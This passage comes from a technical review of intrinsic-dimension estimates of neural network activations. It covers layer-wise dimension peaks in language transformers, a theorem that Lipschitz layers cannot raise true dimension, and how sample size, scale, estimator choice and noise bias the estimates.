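In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector. The researchers drew 50,000 passages of 20 tokens each from novels, from Wikipedia and from the Pile, a mixed collection of documents. They split each source's passages into five sets of 10,000 and recorded the last token's vector at every layer.

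They estimated the dimension with Gride, using the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours. For each model and text source, they plotted the estimate against k and chose k by eye from the range where the curve levelled off, usually around 32. Halving or doubling k changed the estimates very little, so the profile is less likely to reflect noise at the shortest distances.

Intrinsic dimension had a pronounced peak in all five models, though the estimates were far below the ambient dimension even there. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five also had a second peak near the output, which was smaller than the first in every model except OLMo. The main peak also appeared in a smaller and a larger version of Pythia, and passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two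 models tested.

Cheng and colleagues then shuffled the tokens of each text source before cutting it into passages, which preserves token frequencies and passage lengths but destroys grammar and meaning. The estimates stayed low throughout the layers. Random strings of tokens are less constrained than sentences, so if the peak merely reflected how freely the input varies, shuffling should have raised it. In saved copies of Pythia from different points in its training, the peak grew and sharpened as the model learned.

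#### What changes at the peak

Cheng and colleagues measured how the model rearranges passages by taking each passage's nearest neighbour at one layer and finding its rank among the passage's neighbours at another. They scaled the average rank so that 0 means neighbours at the one layer predict neighbours at the other well, and 1 means they don't predict them at all. Neighbours near the dimension peak poorly predicted neighbours at the model's first layer, so the model had stopped grouping passages as it did at the start.

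Different models also grouped passages similarly at their peaks. Cheng and colleagues counted two layers as similar when the score was below 0.1. With 10,000 passages, a score of 0.1 means a passage's nearest neighbour in one model ranks about 500th on average in the other, so the agreement can be fairly loose. Layers outside the peaks sometimes matched as well.

To see more clearly what the peak layers contain, the experimenters trained probes, which are small nonlinear classifiers, on each layer's vectors. The probes' accuracy at recovering a sentence's length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak. Their accuracy at recognising which words a sentence contained also fell, but recovered after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a specific word. In three other tasks, the probes had to detect swapped neighbouring words, clauses in the wrong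 order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one. Accuracy on these tasks generally reached or approached its maximum within the peak, then stayed roughly level. It levelled off later in OPT than in the other models, consistent with OPT's later peak.

Linear classifiers also reached their final accuracy within the peak on two practical tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and detecting toxic comments, although Cheng and colleagues had located the peak using unrelated text. They conclude that the peak marks the first full analysis of a passage's grammar and meaning, which later layers use to refine the prediction of the next token.

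If that is right, a model that finishes this analysis earlier should predict better, because it has more layers left for refinement. Cheng and colleagues measured each model's surprisal, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. Surprisal tended to be lower when the peak started earlier (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01) and, more weakly, when the peak was higher (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 data points, one for each combination of a model and a text source. The points come from only five models, so they are not independent and the p-values overstate the evidence.

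#### Meaning at the peak or in the valley

Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful representations after the dimension had fallen, while Cheng and colleagues later found them when it was high. Valeriani and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, in which neighbours were most likely to share a sentence's sentiment at the first minimum of the dimension profile. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to methods, because they used the last token and trained classifiers, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors over all positions and judged meaning by nearest neighbours.

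The two findings may be compatible. A trained classifier can pick out a few useful directions and ignore the rest, but nearest neighbours share a label only if that label strongly affects the distances. Information about meaning might therefore become available at the peak and dominate the distances later, once the network has discarded other variation. If so, neither a high nor a low dimension is by itself a sign of abstraction. The profile would show where the representation changes, but researchers would need labels to find out what has changed.

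### Dimension during training

Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tracked the dimension of the last layer as language models trained. They sampled token vectors (usually 60,000), found each one's nearest neighbours (usually 128), ran TwoNN on each neighbourhood, and averaged the results. Local estimates can detect differences between regions of the cloud of vectors.

Further training on one kind of text lowered the dimension estimate mainly for that kind of text. After additional training on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues, the estimates for unseen MultiWOZ dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations, while those for Wikipedia and Reddit text changed by about 0.1. The method detected this change in how the model represents familiar material without using any labels.

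Ruppik and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. They trained a tiny two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, so that 155 plus 88 gives 46. Different runs used between 10% and 50% of all possible sums for training. Every run quickly reached almost perfect accuracy on its training sums, but those trained on 10% or 15% did not generalise within the 60,000 steps examined.

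The estimated dimension of the training examples rose at first in every run. It later fell sharply in the runs that generalised and stayed mostly flat in the other two. A researcher could therefore tell which runs had generalised without testing them on new sums. Ruppik and colleagues describe this as predicting grokking, but the fall began at the same time as the improvement on new sums, so the result better supports using dimension to detect generalisation than to forecast it.

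They also tested whether dimension could show when to stop training. In a model that tracks what a user wants during a conversation, validation loss reached its minimum after about 7,500 training batches, but accuracy kept improving. The estimated dimension kept falling and levelled off at about 25,000 batches, when accuracy did, so in this case dimension was a better guide than validation loss.

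In a model trained to recognise emotions in dialogue, the estimated dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 over the remaining passes. The validation loss rose strongly over the same period, which suggests overfitting. But one of the two accuracy measures kept improving for about three passes because the model got better at rare emotions.

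But a late rise in dimension does not always mean overfitting. In an exploratory test, Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10's small photographs. The dimension of the last hidden layer also dropped and then slowly rose, but they saw no substantial overfitting. A rule based on falling dimension may therefore need checking for each kind of model and task.

### Decisions and brain recordings

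In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi connect the hump to the point where a model settles on an answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 language models and applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN and Gride to the last-token vectors. To see which answer a model favoured at each layer, they converted the intermediate vectors into scores for the words in its vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. In most of the models, the dimension peaked at or slightly before the layer where confident answers first appeared. Larger models tended to peak earlier, and adding worked examples to the prompt made the changes in dimension steeper.

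The hump was clear in the output of each layer's MLP, a component that adds its result to a running vector passed from layer to layer. The running vector changed more gradually. Cheng and colleagues measured the running vector, so the two studies found their humps in different quantities. One study interprets the hump as the completion of a linguistic analysis, and the other as the choice of an answer. These could happen at similar depths, but the studies agree less closely than the similar shapes suggest.

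Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used the layers of language models to predict people's brain responses to language. They report that how well a layer predicts these responses corresponds strongly to its intrinsic dimension. Their initial evidence suggests that this correspondence comes mainly from how the models combine words into larger meanings, and less from next-word prediction.

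In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who had viewed 906 photographs in a scanner. They used language models' vectors for written descriptions of the photographs to predict activity in visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The participants never saw the descriptions, so shared wording cannot explain a successful prediction. In the two language models that predicted best, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, prediction peaked just after the last high-dimensional phase. Agreement with the participants' judgments of which pictures were similar also peaked after that phase.

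In a second comparison, Bavaresco and colleagues tested whether pictures that produce similar brain activity have descriptions that the model represents similarly. For face and body areas, the match was again best just after the high-dimensional phase, at layer 24 in Qwen3 and layers 24–34 in KaLM. For place areas, it was low in the early and middle layers and best near the end, at layer 31 in Qwen3 and layer 46 in KaLM. The dimension profile therefore doesn't mark a single point at which the model's representations become most similar to the brain's.

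### Which claims need the true dimension

These results make a reasonable case that the profile reflects processing. Separately trained models have similar humps, so the shape is unlikely to be an accident of one network. Random weights and shuffled text flatten the profile, so it depends on what the network has learned and on the structure of its input. The estimates also track measurements that do not use neighbour distances, such as test error, probe accuracy and predictions of brain activity. This would be hard to explain if the profile were only an artefact of the estimator.

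All of this requires only that the estimates be reproducible and differ between the cases being compared, even if they are not correct as dimensions. Under TwoNN's assumptions, for example, an estimate of 12 means that the second neighbour is typically 6% farther away than the first, and an estimate of 25 means that it is typically 3% farther. In those terms, Ansuini and colleagues' main correlation is that more accurate networks have a larger relative gap between the first and second neighbours in their last hidden layer. Ruppik and colleagues explicitly rely on changes in the estimate, and warn that its absolute value depends on the sample and the neighbourhood size and is not comparable between architectures.

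Other claims do depend on the true dimension, such as the claim that early layers create new independent directions of variation. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Schulte and Rügamer that the dimension cannot rise through a network of the usual kind. A rising estimate must then reflect something else, such as the rescaling in the brightness experiment.

Some claims depend on the particular values of the dimension estimates. Ansuini and colleagues argue that a network needs an output dimension of at least about 10 to separate 1,000 categories, because ten yes-or-no features can distinguish 1,024 cases, and they note that their estimates are close to 10. But the argument assumes that each dimension carries one such feature, and a network could also place 1,000 categories at separate points along a single curve. Valeriani and colleagues compare their protein estimates of 5 to 7 with values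 of 6 to 12 from direct comparisons of protein sequences. They infer that the middle layers capture how many ways the proteins can vary through evolution, which would follow only if both sets of numbers measure the same dimension.

A falling dimension estimate only partly supports the claim that later layers compress the data. It can show that distances between neighbouring activations have changed in a way that is associated with better generalisation. But researchers can't conclude that fewer coordinates are now enough to describe the activations unless they know that the estimate tracks the true dimension.

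## The case that the estimates do not measure dimension

The estimated dimension of a network's activations usually rises over the early layers. In work presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. If they are right, the rising estimates in the early layers measure something other than dimension.

### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

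A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. Doubling every coordinate is Lipschitz with L = 2. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero. It sends 0.0001 to 0.01, which is a hundred times as far from zero, and this factor grows without limit as the input approaches zero.

Suppose the inputs spread over a d-dimensional manifold, so that a small ball of radius r around an input x has probability of about c·rᵈ. A layer f with Lipschitz constant L maps every input within distance r/L of x to a point within distance r of f(x). The ball of radius r around f(x) therefore has at least the probability of the ball of radius r/L around x, which is about c·(r/L)ᵈ, or (c/Lᵈ)·rᵈ. The factor 1/Lᵈ may be very small, but it does not change the pointwise dimension, which depends only on how quickly the probability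 falls as the ball shrinks. The probability of the ball around f(x) falls no faster than rᵈ, so the output's dimension is at most d.

A layer can lower the dimension, for example by projecting a surface onto a line. If f has an inverse that is also Lipschitz, the same argument applies to the inverse, so the dimension stays the same, but most networks are not guaranteed to have such an inverse. A composition of Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz, so the dimension cannot rise over any number of layers, however large the Lipschitz constant L is.

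Schulte and Rügamer prove the same result for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition, which is based on covering a set with small pieces. Their proof also shows why continuity alone is not enough. If the new distances can scale with the square root of the original distances, the dimension can double, as it does when a continuous curve fills an entire square.

Researchers already knew that nearest-neighbour estimates are too low in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed this with 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, where TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it increased. The estimates also put the early layers of a network in the wrong order, because they rise there while the true dimension stays level or falls. The usual response to the bias, which is to treat the estimates as lower bounds and only compare layers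 with one another, therefore fails for these layers. According to the theorem, the later fall in the estimate may reflect a real fall in dimension, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the estimator tracks the dimension any better there.

The result also holds if the inputs lie on several manifolds of different dimensions, because the pointwise dimension depends only on each point's surroundings. To check whether mixing categories could explain the rise, Schulte and Rügamer plotted separate TwoNN estimates for the seven largest ImageNet categories in ResNet-34. The estimates rose within each category, and AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 gave similar results.

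### Attention, normalisation and the last token

The theorem applies to a trained network with fixed, finite weights. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling and residual additions (which add a layer's input to its output) are all Lipschitz. Schulte and Rügamer also count normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, as Lipschitz. Some of these layers divide a vector by its spread, which would magnify small differences without limit as the spread approached zero. Standard implementations prevent this by adding a small constant before dividing.

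Ordinary self-attention has no single L that works for all inputs, because it multiplies activations together and so becomes more sensitive as they grow. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to such a set. Hard switches, such as a component that activates only the k highest-scoring parts of a network, are discontinuous. These exceptions seem minor, because the proof uses only very small balls, so it requires a finite L only in a small neighborhood around almost every input. A hard switch fails this requirement only for inputs exactly on its boundary.

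The theorem has a larger gap when applied to transformers. It requires each layer's cloud to be a function of the previous layer's cloud, which is true of a convolutional network if researchers record the whole layer. In a transformer, however, attention computes the last token's new vector partly from the vectors at earlier positions. The cloud of last-token vectors at one layer is therefore not a function of the same cloud one layer earlier, and its dimension can rise.

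Many image transformers, for example, collect information about the image at an extra position, the CLS token. This token starts with the same vector for every image, so the cloud of CLS vectors begins as a single point, with dimension 0. Attention then brings in information from the image, which can give the cloud a positive dimension. The theorem still implies that this dimension cannot exceed that of the images, but it does not rule out a rise from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer analysed CLS vectors in their image transformers and last-token vectors in their language models, so the rises they found there do not contradict the theorem as the rise in ResNet-34 does. This objection is deduced from how attention works, not taken from a published finding.

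### Why text activations have dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument that closes this gap. A model's vocabulary is finite, and so is the length of any prompt, so one could list all possible prompts, starting with those of one token, then two tokens, and so on. A set that can be listed this way is called countable. The model produces one vector per layer for each position in a prompt, so the set of vectors it can produce at a layer is countable too.

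The set of possible prompts is countable, so any probability distribution over it puts all its probability on individual prompts. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, then a ball of any radius r around its vector has a probability P(r) of at least one in a billion. As r goes to zero, log P(r) never drops below about −20.7, while log r goes to minus infinity. The pointwise dimension is the limit of log P(r) / log r, so it is zero at every layer. This argument does not require the layers to be Lipschitz, and it covers last-token vectors. Taken literally, it implies that every positive dimension researchers have reported for a language model's text activations is wrong.

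The argument is correct, but it relies on distances far smaller than those between points in any real sample. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different passages of 20 tokens, and we can't learn the gaps in the full set from a sample of 10,000. The same reasoning would apply to stored images, because each pixel can take only finitely many values. Schulte and Rügamer reject that extension because light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it, whereas nothing lies between two words. This is a good reason to model images as a continuum, but a continuum could also be a useful approximation for text activations if the gaps between possible vectors are negligible compared with the distances between sampled ones.

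The argument is stronger for vocabulary embeddings, because researchers can measure the complete set. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites estimates that grow from 25 for Pythia-410M to 122 for the larger Pythia-12B. There are no further points to reveal finer structure, so these estimates can only describe how the existing points are spaced.

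### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer then tried to find out what the estimates do measure. Using the 10,000 WikiText prompts and six Gride scales described earlier, they found that the estimates rose in all three of their language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B), especially in the early layers.

The distances between neighbours also grew through the layers. In the early layers, the first and second neighbours moved away by about as much as the 32nd and 64th did, which pushed the ratios between distances towards 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, their ratio is 1.2, which gives a TwoNN estimate of 5.5. If both neighbours move 4 units away, the ratio drops to 1.04 and the estimate rises to 25.5. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster than the nearer ones, and the estimates fell slightly.

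Distances concentrate when the ambient dimension (the number of coordinates) is high, but this cannot explain why the estimates change between layers in the three language models, which all have 4,096 coordinates at every layer. The number of coordinates does not match the profile of estimates in image networks either. VGG-16 has 400,000 to 800,000 coordinates in its middle layers, several times as many as the other networks tested, yet its estimates rise and fall much as those of the ResNets do. When Schulte and Rügamer placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with different numbers of coordinates, the estimates were too low but hardly changed from one space to another.

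The vectors of different prompts might also point in increasingly different directions as the model adds context to them. In the language models, however, the cosine similarity between prompts was roughly constant across layers. In the four convolutional networks, cosine similarity changed across layers in a similar pattern, but that pattern did not resemble the dimension profile.

Vector length looked like a more promising explanation. In the language models and the image transformers, it grew through the layers much as the neighbour distances did. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a language model moves prompts into different regions of the space as it adds the context that distinguishes them. But greater length cannot be the whole explanation. If a layer multiplied every vector by five, the neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2 would move to 5.0 and 6.0, and the estimate would not change.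 Expansion can raise the estimate only if it stretches some directions more than others. In the convolutional networks, the vectors mostly became shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rose in the early layers.

### The match with entropy

Schulte and Rügamer therefore measured how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. They centred the activations and divided each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂, …. The entropy of the eigenvalues is −Σ p log p. It is zero if one direction carries all the variance, and log D if D directions carry equal amounts. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and an entropy of 0.87. Raising e to that power gives 2.4, an effective number of directions similar to the participation ratio, which is 2 here.

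In the language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell again later, as the Gride estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in convolutional networks and image transformers. Entropy can rise without violating the theorem, because a layer can even out the variance by stretching a narrow direction. They conclude that the profile probably reflects changes in how the variance is spread.

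The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the literal reading. It consists mainly of pairs of curves, and any two measures that rise early and fall late will look alike when plotted together. The linear spread also does not determine the nearest-neighbour estimate. Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real activations, and therefore the same entropy apart from sampling error, but the TwoNN estimate for the Gaussian points was far higher.

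Their comparison with untrained networks points the same way, because training changed the TwoNN profile much more than the profile of the principal-component count. That count summarizes the eigenvalues differently from entropy, so this result does not directly refute the match. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites a study of language models during training in which nonlinear intrinsic dimension tracked how the meanings of words combine, while linear dimension tracked more superficial properties of the input. Entropy may well account for much of the layer profile, but the nearest-neighbour estimates also contain information that entropy lacks.

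### A strip that changes its apparent dimension

The theorem concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero, whereas an estimator uses balls large enough to contain neighbours. If 100 points are scattered at random over a flat strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away. That is five times the width of the strip, so neighbours differ almost entirely in their position along its length, and TwoNN will return a value close to 1. With 100,000 points, the nearest neighbour would typically be about 0.00005 away, and the estimate would be close to 2.

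Now suppose a layer multiplies the width by 1,000, which turns the strip into a square. The same 100 points give an estimate of about 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the true dimension was 2 before and after. The estimate doubled because the strip's width, which had been too small to affect the neighbour distances, became large enough to affect them.

The theorem's inequality holds here, but it barely constrains the sample. It guarantees only that a ball of radius 0.1 in the square has at least as much probability as a ball of radius 0.0001 in the strip, and with 100 points, a ball that small will almost never contain a neighbour. Researchers cannot approach the limit by collecting more prompts when the dimension is high. If the dimension is 20, halving the typical neighbour distance takes about a million times as many points.

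The strip suggests a weaker reading of the estimates, as dimension at a stated scale, meaning the slope of log P(r) against log r at a given radius. For the strip, the slope is 2 at radii well below its width and 1 at radii well above it, and both values are correct. On this reading, a rising profile means that the activations vary in more directions at the spacing of the sample, either because the network has amplified small variations or shrunk dominant ones. The theorem rules out the claim that early layers create new independent directions, but not this weaker claim. The weaker claim follows from the definitions alone, and only experiments can show whether real networks behave this way.

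*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* made much of this argument in 2023. It stated that the intrinsic dimension of a smooth manifold cannot rise with depth, and attributed the measured rise to estimating dimension from a discrete set of points. The brightness experiment described earlier fits this explanation.

*Prune and distill* (2022) found a similar hump in rats. It applied TwoNN to recordings from four successive visual areas, and the estimate was lowest in the first area, highest in the third, and lower again in the fourth. This order did not depend on how many neurons the analysis included. The theorem does not apply directly to such recordings, because the cells recorded in one area do not receive all their input from those recorded in the previous area. But the brain could also be discarding dominant information about brightness and contrast.

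Schulte and Rügamer propose that any future estimator should at least give values that never rise as data passes through a Lipschitz network. The strip shows why this is hard. A hundred points scattered over the two-dimensional strip look almost the same as a hundred points on a one-dimensional curve that wanders from side to side within it. An estimator that gives both samples the same value is wrong about at least one of them. To meet the requirement in general, an estimator would need information that is not in the sample, such as a limit on how sharply the set can bend.

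### Published work on scale

The researchers who interpret the layer profile as a record of processing already acknowledge that dimension depends on scale. Cheng and colleagues write that noise hides the true dimension at short distances and that curvature can distort it at long ones, so they looked for a range of neighbours over which the estimate levels off. But they also define intrinsic dimension as the dimension of the set on which the data distribution puts its probability, and for text that dimension is zero. This is the literal definition that Schulte and Rügamer refute, and it doesn't match Cheng and colleagues' own procedure, which measures dimension at a scale.

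A level stretch does not by itself identify the true dimension. The estimate for the strip levels off at both 2 and 1, and with a modest sample only the level stretch at 1 would be visible. A stated scale must also include the sample size, because a point's 32nd neighbour is much farther away among 10,000 points than among a million.

Huang and colleagues (September 2026) accept the theorem. They treat their curves from convolutional networks as evidence about geometry and about how sensitive the estimates are to calibration, not as measurements of the true dimension.

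Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, cite the theorem without disputing it. Baroni and Macocco also worked on the study by Cheng and colleagues. The 2026 experiments show what an estimate can mean at different scales. The team built eleven datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia passages cut off at a noun, and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. They applied Gride to the last-token vectors of eight language models, comparing the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the (k/2)-th, for k from 16 to 512.

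Passages that end in the same noun tend to form a cluster. If each noun ends m passages, a passage has at most m − 1 neighbours that end in the same noun. When k is smaller than m, the neighbours at ranks k/2 and k can both come from this cluster, and the estimate describes how one noun's vector varies with context. When k/2 reaches m, both must come from other clusters, and the estimate describes how the model arranges different nouns. The estimate should therefore start to change at k = m and stop changing at k = 2m. Osman and colleagues found this change where they predicted in all eight models, without fitting any parameters, and the maximum-likelihood estimator gave the same result.

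This can reverse a comparison. With k = 128, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions across nearly all layers of Qwen3-8B. But the 10,000 noun passages contained more than 2,600 different nouns, or about four passages per noun, while the preposition passages contained about 43 prepositions, or about 230 passages per preposition. On average, the noun estimate was therefore based on comparing different words, and the preposition estimate on comparing uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

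However, the estimates peaked in the middle layers both within the clusters of single nouns and across different nouns. The peak is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one scale, which supports reading the profile as a real change in the geometry. It is still unclear whether the estimates measure dimension at a stated scale or reflect entropy, because spreading the variance over more directions could raise them at both scales.

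A second, sharper peak near the output appeared only in datasets at the point of transition. In the last layers, the clusters of same-noun passages partly dissolve. In the more diverse datasets, the share of a passage's closest neighbours that end in the same noun falls from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The estimate rises because it now reflects the arrangement of different nouns, whereas in earlier layers it reflected single nouns. Osman and colleagues therefore regard this peak as an artefact. Cheng and colleagues also found a second peak near the output, using passages that ended at arbitrary points. Each common word must have ended many of those passages and each rare word only a few, so their estimates probably mixed neighbourhoods that shared a final word with neighbourhoods that did not. The same change of neighbours might explain their second peak, but testing that would require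 repeating their analysis with the final words controlled.

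## Whether the estimates survive changes in sample, noise and coordinates

Osman and colleagues' results for nouns and prepositions show that the mix of inputs can reverse a comparison. An estimate can also change when only the number of inputs, the noise or the coordinates change. Some of these changes raise or lower the estimates for all layers together, which matters little when comparing layers, but others can alter how the estimates vary from layer to layer.

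### Why few inputs lower the participation ratio

When the activation vectors are centred and all have the same length, the participation ratio is the inverse of the average squared cosine over all pairs of inputs. If the true participation ratio is 100, the squared cosine between the vectors for two different inputs averages 0.01, so the vectors are typically nearly perpendicular.

The bias comes from pairing each input with itself. A sample of P inputs has P² ordered pairs. P of them are self-pairs with a cosine of 1, and they add 1/P to the average. With 48 inputs, the self-pairs add 0.021, about twice as much as all the other pairs together. Having few neurons does similar damage. Cosines computed from Q randomly chosen neurons fluctuate around their true values, which adds about 1/Q to the average square. Chun and colleagues derive the resulting law:

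1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

where γ is the true participation ratio, for unlimited inputs and neurons. They compare it to the law for electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance matters most. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the law predicts these estimates:

| True value | 48 inputs | 483 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 45 | 49 |
| 100 | 32 | 81 | 97 |
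| 200 | 38 | 137 | 187 |

With 48 inputs, a fourfold difference in true dimension shrinks to a factor of 1.6 in the estimates. The table also shows that comparing groups of different sizes can be misleading. If one topic has 48 prompts and another has 483, their estimates could be 32 and 81 even though both clouds have a true dimension of 100.

The derivation assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that the vectors have equal lengths. When lengths vary, Chun and colleagues replace P with an effective number of inputs. For example, if a tenth of the inputs produce long vectors and the rest produce vectors close to zero, 483 inputs count as about 48, and the estimate for a true value of 100 falls from 81 to about 32.

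Their correction leaves out the self-pairs. Centring complicates this, because the average subtracted from each vector comes from the same sample. The full formula therefore averages products of activations from up to four inputs and two neurons, using only combinations in which all the inputs differ and the neurons differ too, so it needs at least four inputs. The numerator and denominator of the corrected ratio are each unbiased, but dividing one by the other leaves a small bias.

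### Tests of the correction

Chun and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial data with a true participation ratio of 50 and added noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law gives an uncorrected estimate of about 29.

They also used four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans. Nobody knows the true value for these, so they tested whether a small part of a dataset gave the same estimate as the whole. The corrected estimate changed least with sample size. This is good evidence that the correction removes the effect of sample size, but the test can't show that the recordings are representative of the brain area.

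The language-model test used 483 sentences in each of nine languages, run through Llama 3, and took the last token's vector, which has 4,096 coordinates. With fewer sentences, the uncorrected estimate for the last layer fell, while the corrected estimate hardly changed. Correcting only for the number of inputs worked just as well, as expected when every neuron in the layer is available.

When the layer profile was computed from a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimates were much too low. They still rose towards the middle layers and fell again, as the corrected estimates did, but only the corrected profile showed finer features.

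The overall shape survived because the law adds the same 1/P + 1/Q to the inverse of the true value at every layer, so a layer with a higher true value still gets a higher estimate. The order could change only if vector lengths vary much more in some layers than in others, which would make the effective number of inputs differ between layers. A small sample is therefore unlikely to cause a hump in the participation ratio, although it can make the peak look far too low.

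### Sample size and nearest neighbours

A different limit applies to the correlation dimension, which comes from counting pairs of points closer together than a given radius. Eckmann and Ruelle derived it in *Fundamental Limitations for Estimating Dimensions and Lyapunov Exponents in Dynamical Systems* (1992). N points form about N²/2 pairs. In d dimensions, the share of pairs closer than a fraction ρ of the cloud's diameter is about ρᵈ, so the sample contains about (N²/2)·ρᵈ such pairs. To measure a slope between radius ρ and the full diameter, a researcher needs at least a few of them. Ignoring the factor of 2, this requires

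d < 2 log N / log(1/ρ).

If the radii must span a factor of ten, the largest dimension the method can detect from N points is 2 log₁₀ N. That is about 5 for 500 points, 8 for 10,000 and 12 for a million.

Ansuini and colleagues reported TwoNN estimates above 100 from 500 images per category. Eckmann and Ruelle's limit applies to methods that measure a slope over a wide range of radii, which TwoNN doesn't do. TwoNN's relative random error depends on the number of points but not on the dimension, so it can return a large, repeatable estimate from a few hundred points.

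TwoNN's estimate can still be wrong, because it assumes a constant density out to the second neighbour. For a point at the centre of a ball containing 10,000 evenly scattered points, the nearest neighbour is typically 4% of the way to the edge in 3 dimensions, 62% in 20 dimensions and 91% in 100. Most points are not at the centre, so the balls around them extend past the edge of the cloud, where there are no points. The second neighbour is then farther away than it would be at constant density, which makes the estimate too low. This bias grows with the dimension, but TwoNN has no maximum detectable dimension, unlike the correlation dimension, which is subject to Eckmann and Ruelle's limit.

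More data reduces this bias very slowly. With ten times as many points, the nearest neighbour is about 21% closer in 10 dimensions, but only about 2% closer in 100. If an estimate near 100 hardly changes with ten times as many inputs, that is weak evidence that the bias is small, since the neighbours are still at almost the same distances.

### Accuracy on known manifolds

Researchers can measure the bias directly by sampling points from artificial manifolds whose dimension they know. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues compared ten estimators on 24 such manifolds without noise, drawing 20 samples from each. These are some of the results:

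| Estimator | Mean error | Estimates off by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DANCo | 6% | 14% |
| TwoNN | 11% | 44% |
| Maximum likelihood | 19% | 60% |
| Correlation dimension | 38% | 66% |
| Local principal components | 50% | 63% |

DANCo (dimensionality from angle and norm concentration) uses the distances to a point's neighbours and the angles between them. It simulates balls of every candidate dimension, each with as many points as the data, and picks the dimension whose distances and angles best match the data's. The simulated balls are as short of points as the data, so much of the resulting bias cancels. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2025 survey by Binnie and colleagues ranks DANCo first or among the most accurate estimators, and another 2025 comparison found a faster version of it the most reliable in high dimensions.

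TwoNN does well in this test because the samples are clean. It uses only the two closest neighbours of each point, so its assumptions stay nearly true on clean data, especially when the dimension is low. It loses this advantage on noisy data, because noise distorts the shortest distances first, and in high dimensions, because even the nearest neighbour is far away.

The ranking of estimators also depends on their settings. Huang and colleagues used ten neighbours for DANCo in their main comparison. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tuned the settings of eight estimators to each dataset, and varied the number of neighbours, curvature, noise and sample size separately. Their design is more useful to a researcher with a new set of activations, because an average over many manifolds doesn't show which kind of error is likely for that set.

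#### When the best estimator fails

DANCo's simulated balls are a good reference only if they resemble the data. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of having some vectors much longer than others, as can happen with neural activations. They generated points from a 70-dimensional Gaussian, multiplied each point by its own random factor, and placed the results in a 100-dimensional space. The true dimension was still 70, but DANCo estimated 23 when the factors had a moderate spread, chosen to resemble the variation in image data.

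The short vectors cause the error. In high dimensions, points closer to the centre of the cloud also tend to be closer to everything else, so they appear as neighbours too often. This makes the angles between neighbours smaller than any in the simulated balls. When Huang and colleagues divided out the random factors, the estimate returned to 72. Using only the spread of the angles around their average gave 67, and using only distances gave 71.

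The choice greatly changes the estimates for real networks. On the activations of four image classifiers, the version that ignored the average angle peaked at between 115 and 248, while the version that used it gave between 17 and 37 at the same layers. Estimates from the version that ignored the angle rose and fell through the network much as those from TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator did. The level of the profile therefore depends heavily on the estimator, while its broad shape is more robust. The agreement on shape is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated methods, because all three rely on ratios of neighbour distances and can make the same mistake.

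### What noise does to neighbour distances

Suppose each of D coordinates contains independent noise with variance σ². The noise in two points then adds an average of 2Dσ² to the squared distance between them. When D is large, this amount is nearly the same for every pair. With 4,096 coordinates, for example, its standard deviation is about 2% of its mean. Adding a near-constant to every squared distance pushes the ratios between distances towards 1.

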